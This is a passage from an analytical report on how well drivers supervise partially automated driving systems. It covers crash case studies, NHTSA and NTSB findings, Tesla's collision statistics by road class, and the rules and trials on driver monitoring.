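| 29 and 26 | Car warns the driver to look at the road (29 s) | Car warns the driver to look at the road (26 s) |
| 12 | Stopped Honda is in the line of sight | |
| 8 | Car warns the driver again | |
| 5 | Driver is looking mostly at the navigation screen | Stopped Hyundai comes into view, and the car records the driver's gaze as forward |
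| 2.4 and 2.3 | Last moment for hard braking (2.4 s, calculated) | Last moment for hard braking (2.3 s, calculated) |
| 0.4 | | Sensors register a stationary vehicle, with the lowest level of confidence |
| 0.2 | Driver's final glance at the road begins | Car requests a collision warning during the last 0.2 s |
| 0 | Impact at 75 mph | Impact at 72 mph |

The San Antonio driver had an unusually long time to react. The road was straight and lit, and an attentive person driving by hand would have had about 9.5 seconds to start braking. If a supervising driver had waited for the car to brake as it normally does, they would still have had 4.3 seconds after it failed to do so.

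Adaptive cruise control was not going to slow the car for the Honda. Above 65 mph, Ford's system ignores vehicles that its sensors have never detected moving, because Ford wanted to avoid sudden braking for signs and bridges. The owner's manual doesn't mention this. Automatic emergency braking remained on, but Ford told the NTSB that it wouldn't expect such a system to reach the confidence needed to brake under these conditions. A driver who had often felt the car slow down for traffic could reasonably but wrongly have expected it to do the same for the Honda.

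That expectation mattered little because the driver wasn't watching the road closely. In the last five seconds, he looked back and forth between the navigation screen and the windscreen. The NTSB put his time looking ahead at no more than 0.4 seconds in its factual chapter and about 1 second in its analysis. Either way, he had little chance to see that the Honda wasn't moving. At night on a nearly empty road, a driver judges this mainly from how quickly the vehicle ahead seems to grow, and nothing had led him to expect a stationary car.

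The NTSB cites two experiments that illustrate the effect of such glances. In a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens, drivers who had looked inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds took an average of 2 seconds to respond to a hazard and crashed more often. Those who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds took 1.5 seconds, and none crashed. In the other, by Kosovicheva and colleagues, people watched brief clips of road scenes, only 1% of which contained a hazard, and missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time.

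The driver had bought the car new and driven it nearly 12,000 miles, so inexperience is a poor explanation. The NTSB blamed distraction caused by overreliance on the automation. It also noted that the Honda's driver was heavily intoxicated, which may explain why he had stopped in the middle lane.

The Philadelphia crash is harder to interpret. The driver had drunk alcohol and used cannabis, and the car was doing 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. A camera image from two seconds before impact shows her facing forward and holding a dark object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. The car's monitoring system rated her attentive.

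Her speed also left her much less time to brake. The Hyundai came into view at least 524 feet away, which at 71 mph left 2.8 seconds to start braking hard. At the 45 mph limit, the same distance would have left 6.5 seconds.

Drivers without automation had trouble with both obstacles too. In San Antonio, a driver ahead of the Ford changed lanes and narrowly avoided the Honda. In Philadelphia, a driver swerved around the stopped cars, lost control and hit the roadside barriers. Drunk and distracted people also hit stationary cars when driving without automation, so the Philadelphia file can't show that this crash would not have happened in an ordinary car.

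### How long the hazard was visible

A single crash may be unusual, so a large set of crashes is useful even without a crash rate. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, expanded its investigation of Autopilot in June 2022, partly to examine whether the system undermined the driver's supervision. The investigation's closing summary, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), covers 956 crashes reported up to August 2023.

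The agency set aside 489 of the crashes because the data were insufficient, another driver was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was otherwise unrelated. It sorted the other 467 into three groups. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. In 145, the car left a slippery road, and in 111, the driver had apparently switched off the automatic steering unintentionally.

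For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators had enough data to measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives the results:

| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

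In 59 of the 109 crashes, the driver could have seen the hazard for at least 5 seconds before impact. At 70 mph, hard braking has to start 2.2 seconds before impact, which leaves at least 2.8 seconds to recognise the hazard and respond. Most people driving by hand need less time than that in an emergency, so a driver who was watching and ready to brake should have been able to avoid most of these 59 crashes.

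In 135 incidents with suitable data, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and 78% steered that late or not at all.

These numbers don't show that half of all Autopilot failures leave 5 seconds to respond, because they come from a selected set of crashes. The closing summary describes the frontal group as crashes in which an attentive driver had enough time to avoid or soften the impact, so the group was partly selected for being avoidable. The table also omits failures that drivers corrected, which should be easier to do when there is more time. It is more striking that drivers still crashed when they could have seen the hazard 10 seconds ahead.

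The table also doesn't show why the drivers didn't act. The pedal and steering logs would look the same for a driver who was reading a message and one who saw the stopped lorry but expected the car to brake. Most of the drivers who crashed in the Swedish test-track experiments saw the obstacle but expected the car to avoid it. The BlueCruise drivers, whose cars recorded gaze or an image, seem more like the driver reading a message.

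In the crashes on slippery roads, the car usually left its lane almost as soon as it lost grip, so even a driver who was watching would have had little time to recover it. Supervision would have had to start earlier, with the decision not to use the system on a wet road.

Even the crash counts are incomplete. Tesla mostly receives data from crashes that set off an airbag or similar device, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to US police. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB called.

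NHTSA concluded that Autopilot combined weak checks on the driver with a design that encouraged too much confidence. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to change the warnings. In April 2024, the agency closed the investigation and opened another the same day into whether the recall had worked.

### Warnings that come too late

In most takeover experiments, the car warns the driver in advance, but a system that detects its mistake late can only warn late. NHTSA found such late warnings in Autopilot crashes at emergency scenes. According to Fortune (2022), drivers should have seen the emergency vehicles an average of eight seconds before impact, but Autopilot gave up control, on average, less than one second before impact. Many of the drivers had their hands on the wheel.

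The driver of a Xiaomi SU7 had slightly more time in a crash that killed three young women in China's Anhui province on 29 March 2025. The car was travelling at 116 km/h on an expressway, with navigation-assisted driving on, when it approached roadworks. According to Xiaomi's published timeline, the car warned of an obstacle and began to slow down. The driver took over about a second later, and the car hit a concrete barrier at about 97 km/h, between two and four seconds after the warning.

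That driver responded quickly compared with drivers in the takeover experiments. But at 116 km/h, a car has to start braking hard at least 2.3 seconds before it would otherwise hit an obstacle. A driver who responds one second after the warning therefore needs the warning at least 3.3 seconds ahead. Xiaomi's times are in whole seconds, which is too imprecise to determine whether a perfect emergency stop would have worked, but they do show that a prompt takeover doesn't guarantee a safe outcome.

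Poor visibility raises the same problem, and NHTSA has been investigating it in Tesla's FSD since October 2024. The investigation began after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. In March 2026, the agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. The analysis covers 3.2 million cars, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*.

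Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that the investigators were looking at nine crashes at the time. Tesla's system had failed to detect that visibility was poor and didn't alert drivers until just before impact. In several cases it lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla said a software update would have affected about a third of the crashes, but NHTSA found failures both before and after updates.

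Fog often thickens over many seconds, and a low sun is predictable, so a car could warn its driver when its cameras begin to lose their view, well before it reaches anything it might hit. If the warning comes only when an obstacle appears, the driver has to respond in the same poor visibility that obscured the cameras' view. The National Academies put reaction time in those conditions at 5 seconds or more.

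### Traffic from the side

Some of the best-known Autopilot crashes happened on fast roads with junctions, where traffic can cross the car's path. In May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a lorry turned left across a divided highway in front of a Tesla Model S. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the car passed under the trailer, which sheared off the car's roof.

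In Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 travelling at nearly 70 mph ran under a trailer crossing the road. The NTSB found that the driver had switched on Autopilot only about ten seconds before the crash. For most of the last eight seconds, the car detected no hands on the wheel. Neither the driver nor the car took evasive action.

This driver had been supervising Autopilot for only ten seconds, far too short a time for a vigilance decrement, the decline in attention that comes with long monitoring. He may have failed to act because he had come to trust the system on earlier trips, or because something else took his eyes off the road. The investigation file doesn't establish which.

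NHTSA describes a similar crash in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023. A Model Y at highway speed hit the side of a lorry that was turning across its path. An attentive driver would have seen the lorry in time. In North Carolina in March 2023, a Model Y at highway speed hit a child who had just got off a school bus. Both the bus and the child would have been visible.

In the Williston and Warrenton crashes, the automated car was the oncoming car, whereas in the left turns calculated earlier it was the one turning. Human drivers often slow down when an oncoming driver misjudges a turn. A car that doesn't recognise the side of a trailer won't, and its driver has to notice that it hasn't slowed.

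### City streets and intersections

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg at 39 mph as she pushed a bicycle across a wide city road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by an automated test car. The car was a prototype with its own driving software, so it wasn't a Level 2 product, but the operator at the wheel was paid to supervise it, much as a driver supervises a Level 2 system.

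The NTSB found that the sensors had first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept changing its classification of her and failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. The operator had been looking at a phone and looked up about one second before impact. To stop in time from 39 mph, the car had to start braking hard at least 1.2 seconds before impact, so even an instant response when the operator looked up would have been too late.

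The Uber operator might well have taken over as quickly as other test drivers once she saw a hazard, but their average takeover times don't include the time before a driver looks up. The NTSB also faulted Uber for poor oversight of its operators and for lacking adequate ways to counter their automation complacency.

#### The stop sign in Key Largo

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S home through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. At about 62 mph, the car passed a stop sign and a flashing red light where the road ended at a T-junction, and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

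A driver who started braking hard two seconds before reaching the sign could still have stopped there. Autopilot didn't respond to stop signs at that time, so McGee had no reason to wait to see whether the car would stop. He also had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. But he testified that he had expected the car to warn him and brake if something was in front of it.

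In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned two thirds of the blame to McGee and one third to Tesla. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026, the trial judge denied Tesla's request to throw out the verdict or retry the case.

The verdict shows that a jury can hold a carmaker partly responsible even when the driver was looking for his phone and pressing the accelerator. It is weaker evidence about attention, because jurors had to weigh Tesla's design and marketing as well as the driver's conduct, and the share of blame they assigned doesn't measure how much the automation raised the chance of a crash.

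#### Red lights and wrong lanes

Newer versions of FSD do respond to stop signs and traffic lights, so their failures are different. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry (PE25012) covering about 2.9 million cars, after reports that FSD drove through red lights, turned into the wrong side of the road or crossed into oncoming lanes. The opening document lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes or fires and 23 injuries. By December 2025, the agency had counted about 80 possible violations.

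Most of the 58 incidents ended without a crash, which makes this set unusual. It may include errors that a driver corrected as well as errors that did no harm by luck. It still can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because many of the reports are owners' complaints, and an owner who brakes in time at a red light the system missed has little reason to write to a regulator.

NHTSA set out to assess whether drivers had enough time to respond. Some drivers said the car gave no warning of what it was about to do as it approached a red light, and the agency thought some moves into opposing lanes gave drivers little notice or opportunity to intervene.

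A missed red light at 35 mph or a drift out of the lane leaves the driver 2 seconds at most, by the earlier calculations. If the crash files from these inquiries come to include gaze and pedal data, they could show whether city drivers mostly fail to look or mostly run out of time. Many drivers in the highway files had time and didn't use it, but the same may not be true in cities.

### Who was in control

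On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left the road at high speed in Katy, Texas, crossed a yard and crashed into a brick house, killing a woman inside. The driver told sheriff's deputies that he had been using automated driving assistance. A Tesla executive replied publicly that the driver had pressed the accelerator and kept pressing it after the crash. No independent party had confirmed either account when TechSpot published *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026) four days after the crash.

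In July, Campbell (2026) reported in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* that the NTSB had confirmed the driver overrode FSD in what appears to be the same crash. Counting the crash as an FSD failure in June, based on the driver's statement, would have been wrong or at least premature.

The statements that FSD was on and that the driver was accelerating could both have been true, because a driver can override the system with the pedal while it is on. The override alone doesn't show why the driver pressed the pedal. The driver may have mistaken one pedal for the other, fallen ill or pressed it deliberately, and each explanation has different implications for supervision.

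InsideEVs reports that in an earlier NTSB case, a Model 3 on Autopilot was following a minivan at about 68 mph and had warned its driver several times that it couldn't detect his hands on the wheel. He accelerated, and the car triggered automatic emergency braking. He then pressed the accelerator to 95%, hit the minivan, left the highway at up to 114 mph and collided with a pickup. He and his wife died. A crash database that recorded only whether Autopilot had been in use would group this crash with the one in Mountain View, even though here the driver overrode the car's automatic braking.

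The opposite mistake in attribution can also occur, when the driver has taken control without knowing it. In the 111 Autopilot crashes with an unintended override, the driver had turned the wheel hard enough to switch off the automated steering, but the cruise control stayed on. The car kept its speed and drifted out of the lane. NHTSA examined 55 of these crashes in detail, and in 43 the car crashed less than five seconds after the override. Nobody was actually steering, although the driver nominally had control. The agency blamed a combination of driver disengagement and the system's design.

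Pressing the accelerator can be part of supervising, as it was for the FSD users who did it to move a hesitating car forward. If one of them misjudges a gap and crashes, the log will record an override. An investigator will need to know what the car was doing in the seconds before to tell whether the driver made a bad correction or had already taken over.

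## Crash rates on highways and city streets

Crash investigations can't show how often supervised cars crash. Crash rates can, but they measure the driver and the system together. The earlier red-light calculation also works for crashes, if a failure means an error that would end in a crash unless the driver stepped in:

crashes per mile = failures per mile × share of failures the driver misses

Suppose a car has one such failure every 1,000 miles and its driver misses 0.1% of them. The car then crashes once every million miles. An update makes failures ten times rarer, but the driver pays less attention and misses 2% of them. The car now crashes once every 500,000 miles, twice as often as before.

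Tesla likewise credits its collision figures to the driver's ability to take over and the driver monitoring system as well as to the software, and argues that judging FSD only by how it performs manoeuvres would misrepresent it. Judging the driver and the system together is a reasonable way to assess a product, but it means that a low crash rate alone is no evidence that drivers are watching.

### Tesla's collision figures by road class

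For its European application, Tesla compared FSD with manually driven Teslas in North America between January and October 2025. The manually driven cars had active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. A major collision is one that sets off an airbag or a similar restraint. Tesla counts a collision as an FSD collision if FSD was active at any point in the five seconds before impact.

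| Road class | FSD major collisions | FSD, per million miles | Manual, per million miles | Difference with FSD (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 142 | 0.118 | 0.213 | 45% lower (34 to 54%) |
| Arterial | 29 | 0.144 | 0.459 | 69% lower (55 to 78%) |
| Urban collector | 162 | 0.383 | 0.760 | 50% lower (41 to 57%) |
| Local street | 49 | 0.597 | 0.999 | 40% lower (21 to 55%) |

Arterials are main through roads with few driveways or stops, and urban collectors are busier streets within towns. The differences are too large to be due to chance. Minor collisions, in which the car's speed changed by at least 8 km/h without triggering a restraint, were 48 to 59% less frequent with FSD.

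The FSD crash rate on local streets is five times the highway rate, but the ratio is nearly the same for manual driving. The reduction with FSD is about as large on urban collectors as on highways, which is somewhat surprising given how little time a supervising driver has to take over at a red light or in a left turn. Perhaps FSD rarely makes dangerous errors there. The road classes are too coarse to test this, because a mile of urban collector may contain several unprotected left turns or none.

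### Easy miles and hard miles

Tesla acknowledges that its comparison doesn't control for traffic density, weather, time of day or driving difficulty. It calls the results observational associations, not causal estimates.

In its data, FSD users drove 63% of their miles on highways, where crashes are rarest, while manual drivers drove 46% of theirs there. With all roads pooled, the FSD crash rate is 61% lower than the manual rate. If the manual drivers had used the same mix of roads as the FSD users, the FSD rate would have been 49% lower.

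Differences within a road class could have a similar effect. Suppose half of all manual miles on urban collectors are difficult and carry three times the crash risk of easy ones, but only a quarter of FSD miles are difficult. The FSD crash rate would then be 25% lower even if the system made no difference to safety. Producing the whole 50% reduction this way would take an extreme imbalance, such as difficult miles being five times as risky and making up only a tenth of FSD miles. Some of this selection probably occurs, since several of the FSD users interviewed in 2024 avoided busy city streets. When a driver takes over before every awkward junction, the hardest stretches also count as manual miles.

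Tesla's comparison with Europe gives another reason for caution, because it shows how much crash rates depend on who is driving and where. On highways, Europeans driving Teslas manually had 0.117 major collisions per million miles, 45% fewer than North Americans driving manually. This difference is as large as the one between FSD and manual driving in North America. FSD in North America had about the same major collision rate as European manual drivers, both on highways (a ratio of 1.00, with an interval from 0.83 to 1.21) and on local streets (0.96, from 0.72 to 1.29). Tesla reasonably considers this a good result, since European roads are safer to begin with.

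The cars may also differ, since Tesla limits its FSD figures to cars with its Hardware 4 computer but describes no such limit for the manual group. In a separate study, Tesla compared only Hardware 4 cars whose owners had enabled FSD and found an even larger difference, with 99% fewer minor collisions during highway lane changes with FSD. Newer cars therefore don't obviously explain the benefit, although drivers may have made the more awkward lane changes by hand.

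Emergency braking is a less reliable measure of safety than collisions. Tesla reports 74 to 84% fewer activations of automatic emergency braking with FSD in North America, and treats each activation as a sign of a near miss. On local streets, there were 84% fewer activations but only 40% fewer major collisions, so the braking figures seem to exaggerate the benefit.

### The sevenfold claim

Tesla also made much bolder claims in a presentation that one of its policy managers sent to Swedish regulators soon after the Dutch approval in April 2026, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026). Tesla claimed that its cars using FSD travel more than seven times further between crashes than the average US driver, and that FSD could have saved 32,000 lives. Researchers interviewed by Reuters said the 32,000 figure is based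 on replacing every vehicle in the country, including lorries and motorcycles, with a Tesla using FSD.

The sevenfold figure compares different kinds of crash. For FSD, Tesla counted crashes that set off airbags. For other cars, it counted crashes after which a vehicle needed towing, a broader category that includes many less severe crashes. The average American car is also much older than the average Tesla and has fewer safety features. Ten of the eleven traffic-safety researchers Reuters consulted called the figures misleading marketing, according to newmobility.news (2026).

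Electrek's *Tesla’s own AI trainers don’t trust ‘Full Self-Driving’ or its safety stats*, an account of an earlier Reuters investigation, puts the exaggeration of the safety benefit at a factor of three. If that factor applies to the sevenfold claim, the remaining benefit is a little over twofold, close to what Tesla finds when it compares cars within its own fleet.

In June 2026, US senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA whether it had checked Tesla's claims or requested the data behind them. They objected that Tesla's five-second window is shorter than the 30 seconds NHTSA uses for crash reports, and that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that would have reported it (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). Both objections also matter for the comparison by road class.

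Tesla did not respond to Reuters' requests for comment. On its safety page, Tesla calls the comparison within its own fleet "most direct and statistically valid" because all the cars report data in the same way. This partly answers the objection about lost reports, since manually driven Teslas can lose their data too. Tesla also says the five-second window allows for the time drivers need to recognise a hazard and take control.

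The older Autopilot crashes give a rough idea of how much Tesla's window matters. Of the 55 crashes with an unintended override that NHTSA examined in detail, 12 happened five seconds or more after the override. If the window missed the same share of all FSD crashes, the reduction on urban collectors would shrink from 50% to about 35%. The window could make FSD look safer than it is, but it probably doesn't account for the whole reduction.

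The senators also want carmakers to report how many cars they operate, how far those cars travel and on what types of road. NHTSA's current reporting order doesn't require mileage, so outsiders can't calculate crash rates from the reported crashes.

### What insurers' researchers found

Studies of insurance claims and police reports compare all crashes of cars that have the feature with those of similar cars that don't, so they don't need to establish whether the automation was on. In 2024, IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), reported that such comparisons for BMW and Nissan vehicles showed no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, likened it to power windows and heated seats, which are conveniences rather than safety features.

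This design avoids the problem of drivers switching the system on when the road is easy. Buyers who choose the feature may still differ from those who don't, and the method can easily miss a moderate effect. In Tesla's North American data, only 19% of major collisions in manual driving happened on highways. If the share is similar for other cars, a highway system that halved crashes whenever it was on, and that drivers used for half their highway miles, would cut a car's total crashes by less than 5%. A similar increase in highway crashes would be just as hard to detect.

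The insurance results and Tesla's figures therefore don't necessarily conflict. The BMW and Nissan systems were also simpler than FSD, so the studies provide little evidence about the safety of a system that makes left turns in a city. But they are evidence against the idea that adding partial automation automatically makes a car much safer.

### Evidence from European roads

Tesla's trained test drivers covered roughly a million miles with FSD in Europe without a major or minor collision that Tesla attributes to the system. That is too little driving to show much. European owners driving Teslas by hand had about 1.2 major or minor collisions per million miles, regardless of fault, and at that rate there is about a 30% chance of driving a million miles without one.

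For this reason, Tesla's European study relies on substitutes such as horn use, indicator use and hard braking. According to Clubic's *Tesla met la pression sur les régulateurs européens*, seven road safety researchers who reviewed the evidence for Reuters found no proof that FSD saves lives. They considered horn and indicator use poor signs of danger, and thought the link between hard braking and crashes was poorly established.

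Tesla later reported that European customers in five countries had no highway collisions in 26.0 million miles with FSD, and 88 in 266.8 million miles of manual driving, between 10 April and 26 July 2026, according to EVWire (2026). At the manual rate, the FSD cars would have had eight or nine collisions, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Tesla has since claimed 4.1 times fewer collisions on all roads over 100 million kilometres, but no independent body has audited the data, according to Clubic's *Tesla repousse encore l’arrivée de son FSD dans l’Union européenne*.

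None of these customers had used FSD in their own country for more than a few months, which may be too short for learned trust to have its full effect. The same figures after two years would be better evidence.

European regulators have data that might settle some of these questions, but they won't release them. Reuters' *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret* reports that the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, calls FSD at least as safe as other driver assistance systems. This comparison with rival products does not show whether FSD is safer than driving by hand. Norway's road authority has told drivers that Tesla's published statistics are more favourable than the data regulators are reviewing. Finland's transport agency said that FSD often makes safer decisions than a human driver, but questioned whether drivers could safely retake control after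 a sudden mistake.

### How well could these drivers be watching?

Even if Tesla's rates are accurate, they are consistent with very different levels of driver attention. The table shows what share of dangerous failures drivers would have to miss to produce the observed rates of major collisions. It assumes that every collision followed a missed failure, but some happen because another driver hits the Tesla, so the true shares are smaller.

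| If the car fails dangerously once every | Share missed on highways | Share missed on urban collectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 miles | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| 10,000 miles | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 100,000 miles | 1.2% | 3.8% |
| 1 million miles | 12% | 38% |

If dangerous failures happen once every 10,000 miles on urban collectors, drivers catch at least 99.6% of them. If drivers instead miss 28%, the share who hit the object on the Swedish test track, the same collision rate implies one dangerous failure about every 730,000 miles, or about every 60 years at 12,000 miles a year. Tesla's figures therefore rule out poor supervision combined with frequent dangerous failures, but they are compatible with poor supervision if such failures are rare.

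The trend over time is ambiguous in the same way. From 2024 to 2025, the major collision rate with FSD on urban collectors fell by 43%. If dangerous failures also fell by 43%, drivers caught the same share of them as before, but if failures fell by 90%, the share that drivers missed rose nearly sixfold. Tesla says that drivers also disengaged the system less often but gives no figures, and fewer disengagements could mean that the car improved or that drivers became less watchful.

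Tesla reports that on North American highways, its cars detected a third as many signs of driver fatigue per mile with FSD as in manual driving. Like the heart-rate measurements described earlier, this is evidence about whether drivers are awake, not whether they are watching the road. If the detector also relies partly on how steadily the car is driven, it could miss signs of fatigue when FSD is steering.

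### Counting interventions by situation

To separate the driver's performance from the car's, researchers need to know how often the car fails in each road situation and how often the driver corrects it. Tesla has published some of this data for trained test drivers, who repeatedly drove fixed routes through Amsterdam, Barcelona, Rome, Paris, Munich and Copenhagen between June and November 2025. They stepped in when they thought it was necessary for safety or to prevent a traffic violation.

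| Situation | Tests | Interventions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 2,707 | 191 | 1 in 14 |
| Highway exit | 861 | 51 | 1 in 17 |
| Traffic light | 34,024 | 846 | 1 in 40 |
| Roundabout | 6,974 | 74 | 1 in 94 |
| Intersection | 73,230 | 572 | 1 in 128 |
| Crosswalk | 47,474 | 161 | 1 in 295 |

At these rates, a driver who encounters ten traffic lights a day would intervene at a light about once every four days, which is often enough to stay wary. Tesla classed none of the events as safety-critical, so most interventions probably didn't prevent a crash. For example, a car that rolls slowly past a stop sign at an empty junction fails the test without endangering anyone. Tesla also chose the routes for their difficulty and has since changed its software.

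There is no comparable public table for customers. A useful one would give interventions per mile and per traffic light, stop sign and left turn, along with the time left before a collision when the driver acted. It would also need to include uncorrected errors, such as running a red light without hitting anyone. Because drivers sometimes take over needlessly, engineers would have to replay each intervention in simulation to estimate what the car would have done without the intervention.

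It would also help to compare new and experienced owners who use the same software version on the same roads. The car should then fail about equally often for both groups, so if experienced owners missed more failures or corrected them later, they were probably supervising less well. Researchers would still have to account for experienced owners using the system in harder places.

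## Whether driver monitoring keeps attention on the road

Carmakers address inattention mainly by monitoring drivers and warning them when they look away. Whether this leaves drivers ready to correct the car's mistakes depends on how soon the car warns them and what they learn from months of warnings.

### What the sensors measure

The 2024 text of the UN rule for Level 2 systems, available on EUR-Lex, requires a car to monitor the driver's hands and the direction of the driver's gaze. The car can use head position if it can't read the eyes, or if the head shows sooner that the driver has looked away. The manufacturer defines which areas are relevant to driving, but can't include the dashboard.

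Under the rule, a look back at the road counts if it lasts long enough for the situation, with a minimum of only 200 milliseconds. The BlueCruise driver in San Antonio looked ahead for longer than that in the last five seconds before the crash, and apparently still didn't see that the Honda was stopped. The rule leaves it to manufacturers to decide how to handle drivers who repeatedly look away briefly.

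The cameras in these cars cannot show whether a driver understands the scene or expects to have to act. ETSC objects to relying on gaze for this reason, and the Swedish test-track experiments support the objection. Most of the drivers who crashed in those experiments were looking at the road, so even a perfect gaze monitor would not have warned them.

Koopman thinks monitoring should develop into attention management, in which the car helps the driver stay alert and drives more cautiously until an inattentive driver recovers. When investigators blame a crash on inattention, he wants them to ask whether the monitor detected it and whether the car then reduced the risk. By this standard, the system performed poorly in both BlueCruise crashes. In Philadelphia, the monitor rated the driver attentive, and in San Antonio, two warnings didn't prevent the crash.

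### Five seconds is longer than most failures

The 2024 rule sets the latest times at which a car must respond to a driver who keeps looking away. Manufacturers can warn sooner.

| Time looking away | Required response, at the latest | Distance covered at 35 mph | Distance covered at 70 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | Request to look at the road | 78 m | 156 m |
| 8 s | Stronger request, with sound or vibration | 125 m | 250 m |
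| 13 s | Instruction to take control at once | 203 m | 407 m |
| 18 s | Car starts bringing itself to a safe stop | 282 m | 563 m |

When the driver's hands are off the wheel, the first warning is also due after 5 seconds, or up to 5 seconds later if the car can confirm that the driver is watching the road. Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, also adds up shorter glances away from the road, with a limit of 10 seconds in any 30. The Munich simulator used the same two limits for eyes off the road.

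By the earlier calculations, an attentive driver has 4.0 seconds to start braking for a stationary queue at 70 mph, 2.0 seconds for a red light at 35 mph and 0.8 seconds when the car rolls into a left turn without yielding. A driver can therefore look away for the entire time in any of these cases without getting a warning.

Shorter glances are fairly safe on a highway but much less so in town. Suppose a driver looks away for 3 seconds in every 10, which stays within both limits, and needs 1.3 seconds to start braking after looking back at the road. If the car fails at a random moment, this driver brakes too late for the queue about 3% of the time and for the red light about 23% of the time. In the left turn, the driver would be too late even without looking away. Real drivers probably look away less when approaching a light, which would lower the 23%.

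The required warnings also apply only above 10 km/h. A car that sets off on a red light at 2 m/s² takes 1.4 seconds to reach that speed, and its driver has only 2.0 seconds to stop it. If the driver is reading a message at the light, the rule therefore doesn't require a warning until most of that time has passed.

A shorter limit has some support. ETSC's *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* cites a 2006 naturalistic study by Klauer and colleagues, in which glances away from the road of more than 2 seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. A May 2026 proposal to UNECE's working party on automated vehicles would have put a threshold of more than 2 seconds of disengagement into the provisions on manoeuvres, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. But a 2-second limit at all times would produce many more warnings, including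 for drivers only reading a road name on the screen.

The evidence behind the present limits is also thin. At a UN session in January 2026, China's delegate asked whether anyone had checked that earlier versions of the rule were safe enough before extending it, and Norway's delegate asked something similar. According to an excerpt from the session report on GlobalAutoRegs, the chair of the drafting group replied that each new version added uses and wasn't meant to correct safety problems. The chair of the parent working party said the working party would welcome safety data.

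On a highway, a warning after 5 seconds of looking away can interrupt a long distraction before the car reaches a hazard. At an intersection, the warning will usually come too late for the driver to respond to a failure, so monitoring has to discourage drivers from looking away in the first place.

### A month of reminders

The best evidence on whether reminders change habits comes from an Autopilot trial that IIHS ran with MIT. In the trial, described in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), 14 people who had never used partial automation each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. They covered just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on. At the time, Autopilot checked attention only through a sensor in the steering wheel.

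The drivers received 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. Roughly half came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough for the sensor to register. Drivers usually responded within about three seconds. Only 72 warnings escalated, and 16 of those ended with the car locking the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. One person accounted for 12 of the lockouts.

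The drivers became better at responding to reminders without becoming more attentive, so escalations alone would be a misleading measure of how well they were supervising. From the first week to the fourth, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26%, while the rate of escalations fell by 64%. Video showed that the drivers were looking away, doing other things and taking both hands off the wheel more often during the warnings and in the 10 seconds before and after. They also took their hands off again sooner after a warning stopped than they had at first.

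A log with few warnings could come from attentive drivers or from drivers who have learned what the monitor accepts. This weakens any argument from warning counts alone, including one based on Tesla's figure that only 2.5% of lane changes followed a recent warning.

The reminders may still have helped, because drivers without them might have looked away even more, and the trial had no such group for comparison. The sample of 14 people was also small, and a camera that tracks the eyes checks attention more directly than a sensor in the wheel. Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, concluded that escalating reminders are very effective at changing what drivers do, but that better safeguards are needed to make sure those changes make drivers more attentive.

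The Volvo trials don't settle the matter either, because the group with the more urgent warnings differed from the others in more than its warnings. Ian Reagan, who led the study, said his team couldn't attribute the differences between the groups to the software.

### Ratings and the 2023 recall

In 2024, IIHS began rating the safeguards in carmakers' partial automation systems. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Most partially automated vehicles lack proper safeguards, IIHS reports*, only one of the first 14 systems, Lexus Teammate, earned an "acceptable" rating. GM's Super Cruise and one version of Nissan's ProPILOT were "marginal". The other 11 were "poor", including Ford's BlueCruise and Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Beta).

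None of the 14 systems IIHS tested met all its requirements for driver monitoring. Ford's systems came close. They reacted well when testers covered the driver's face or the camera, but didn't detect when the driver's hands left the wheel. IIHS president David Harkey took some comfort that each category had at least one system that did well, which he took to mean that carmakers already know how to fix the faults.

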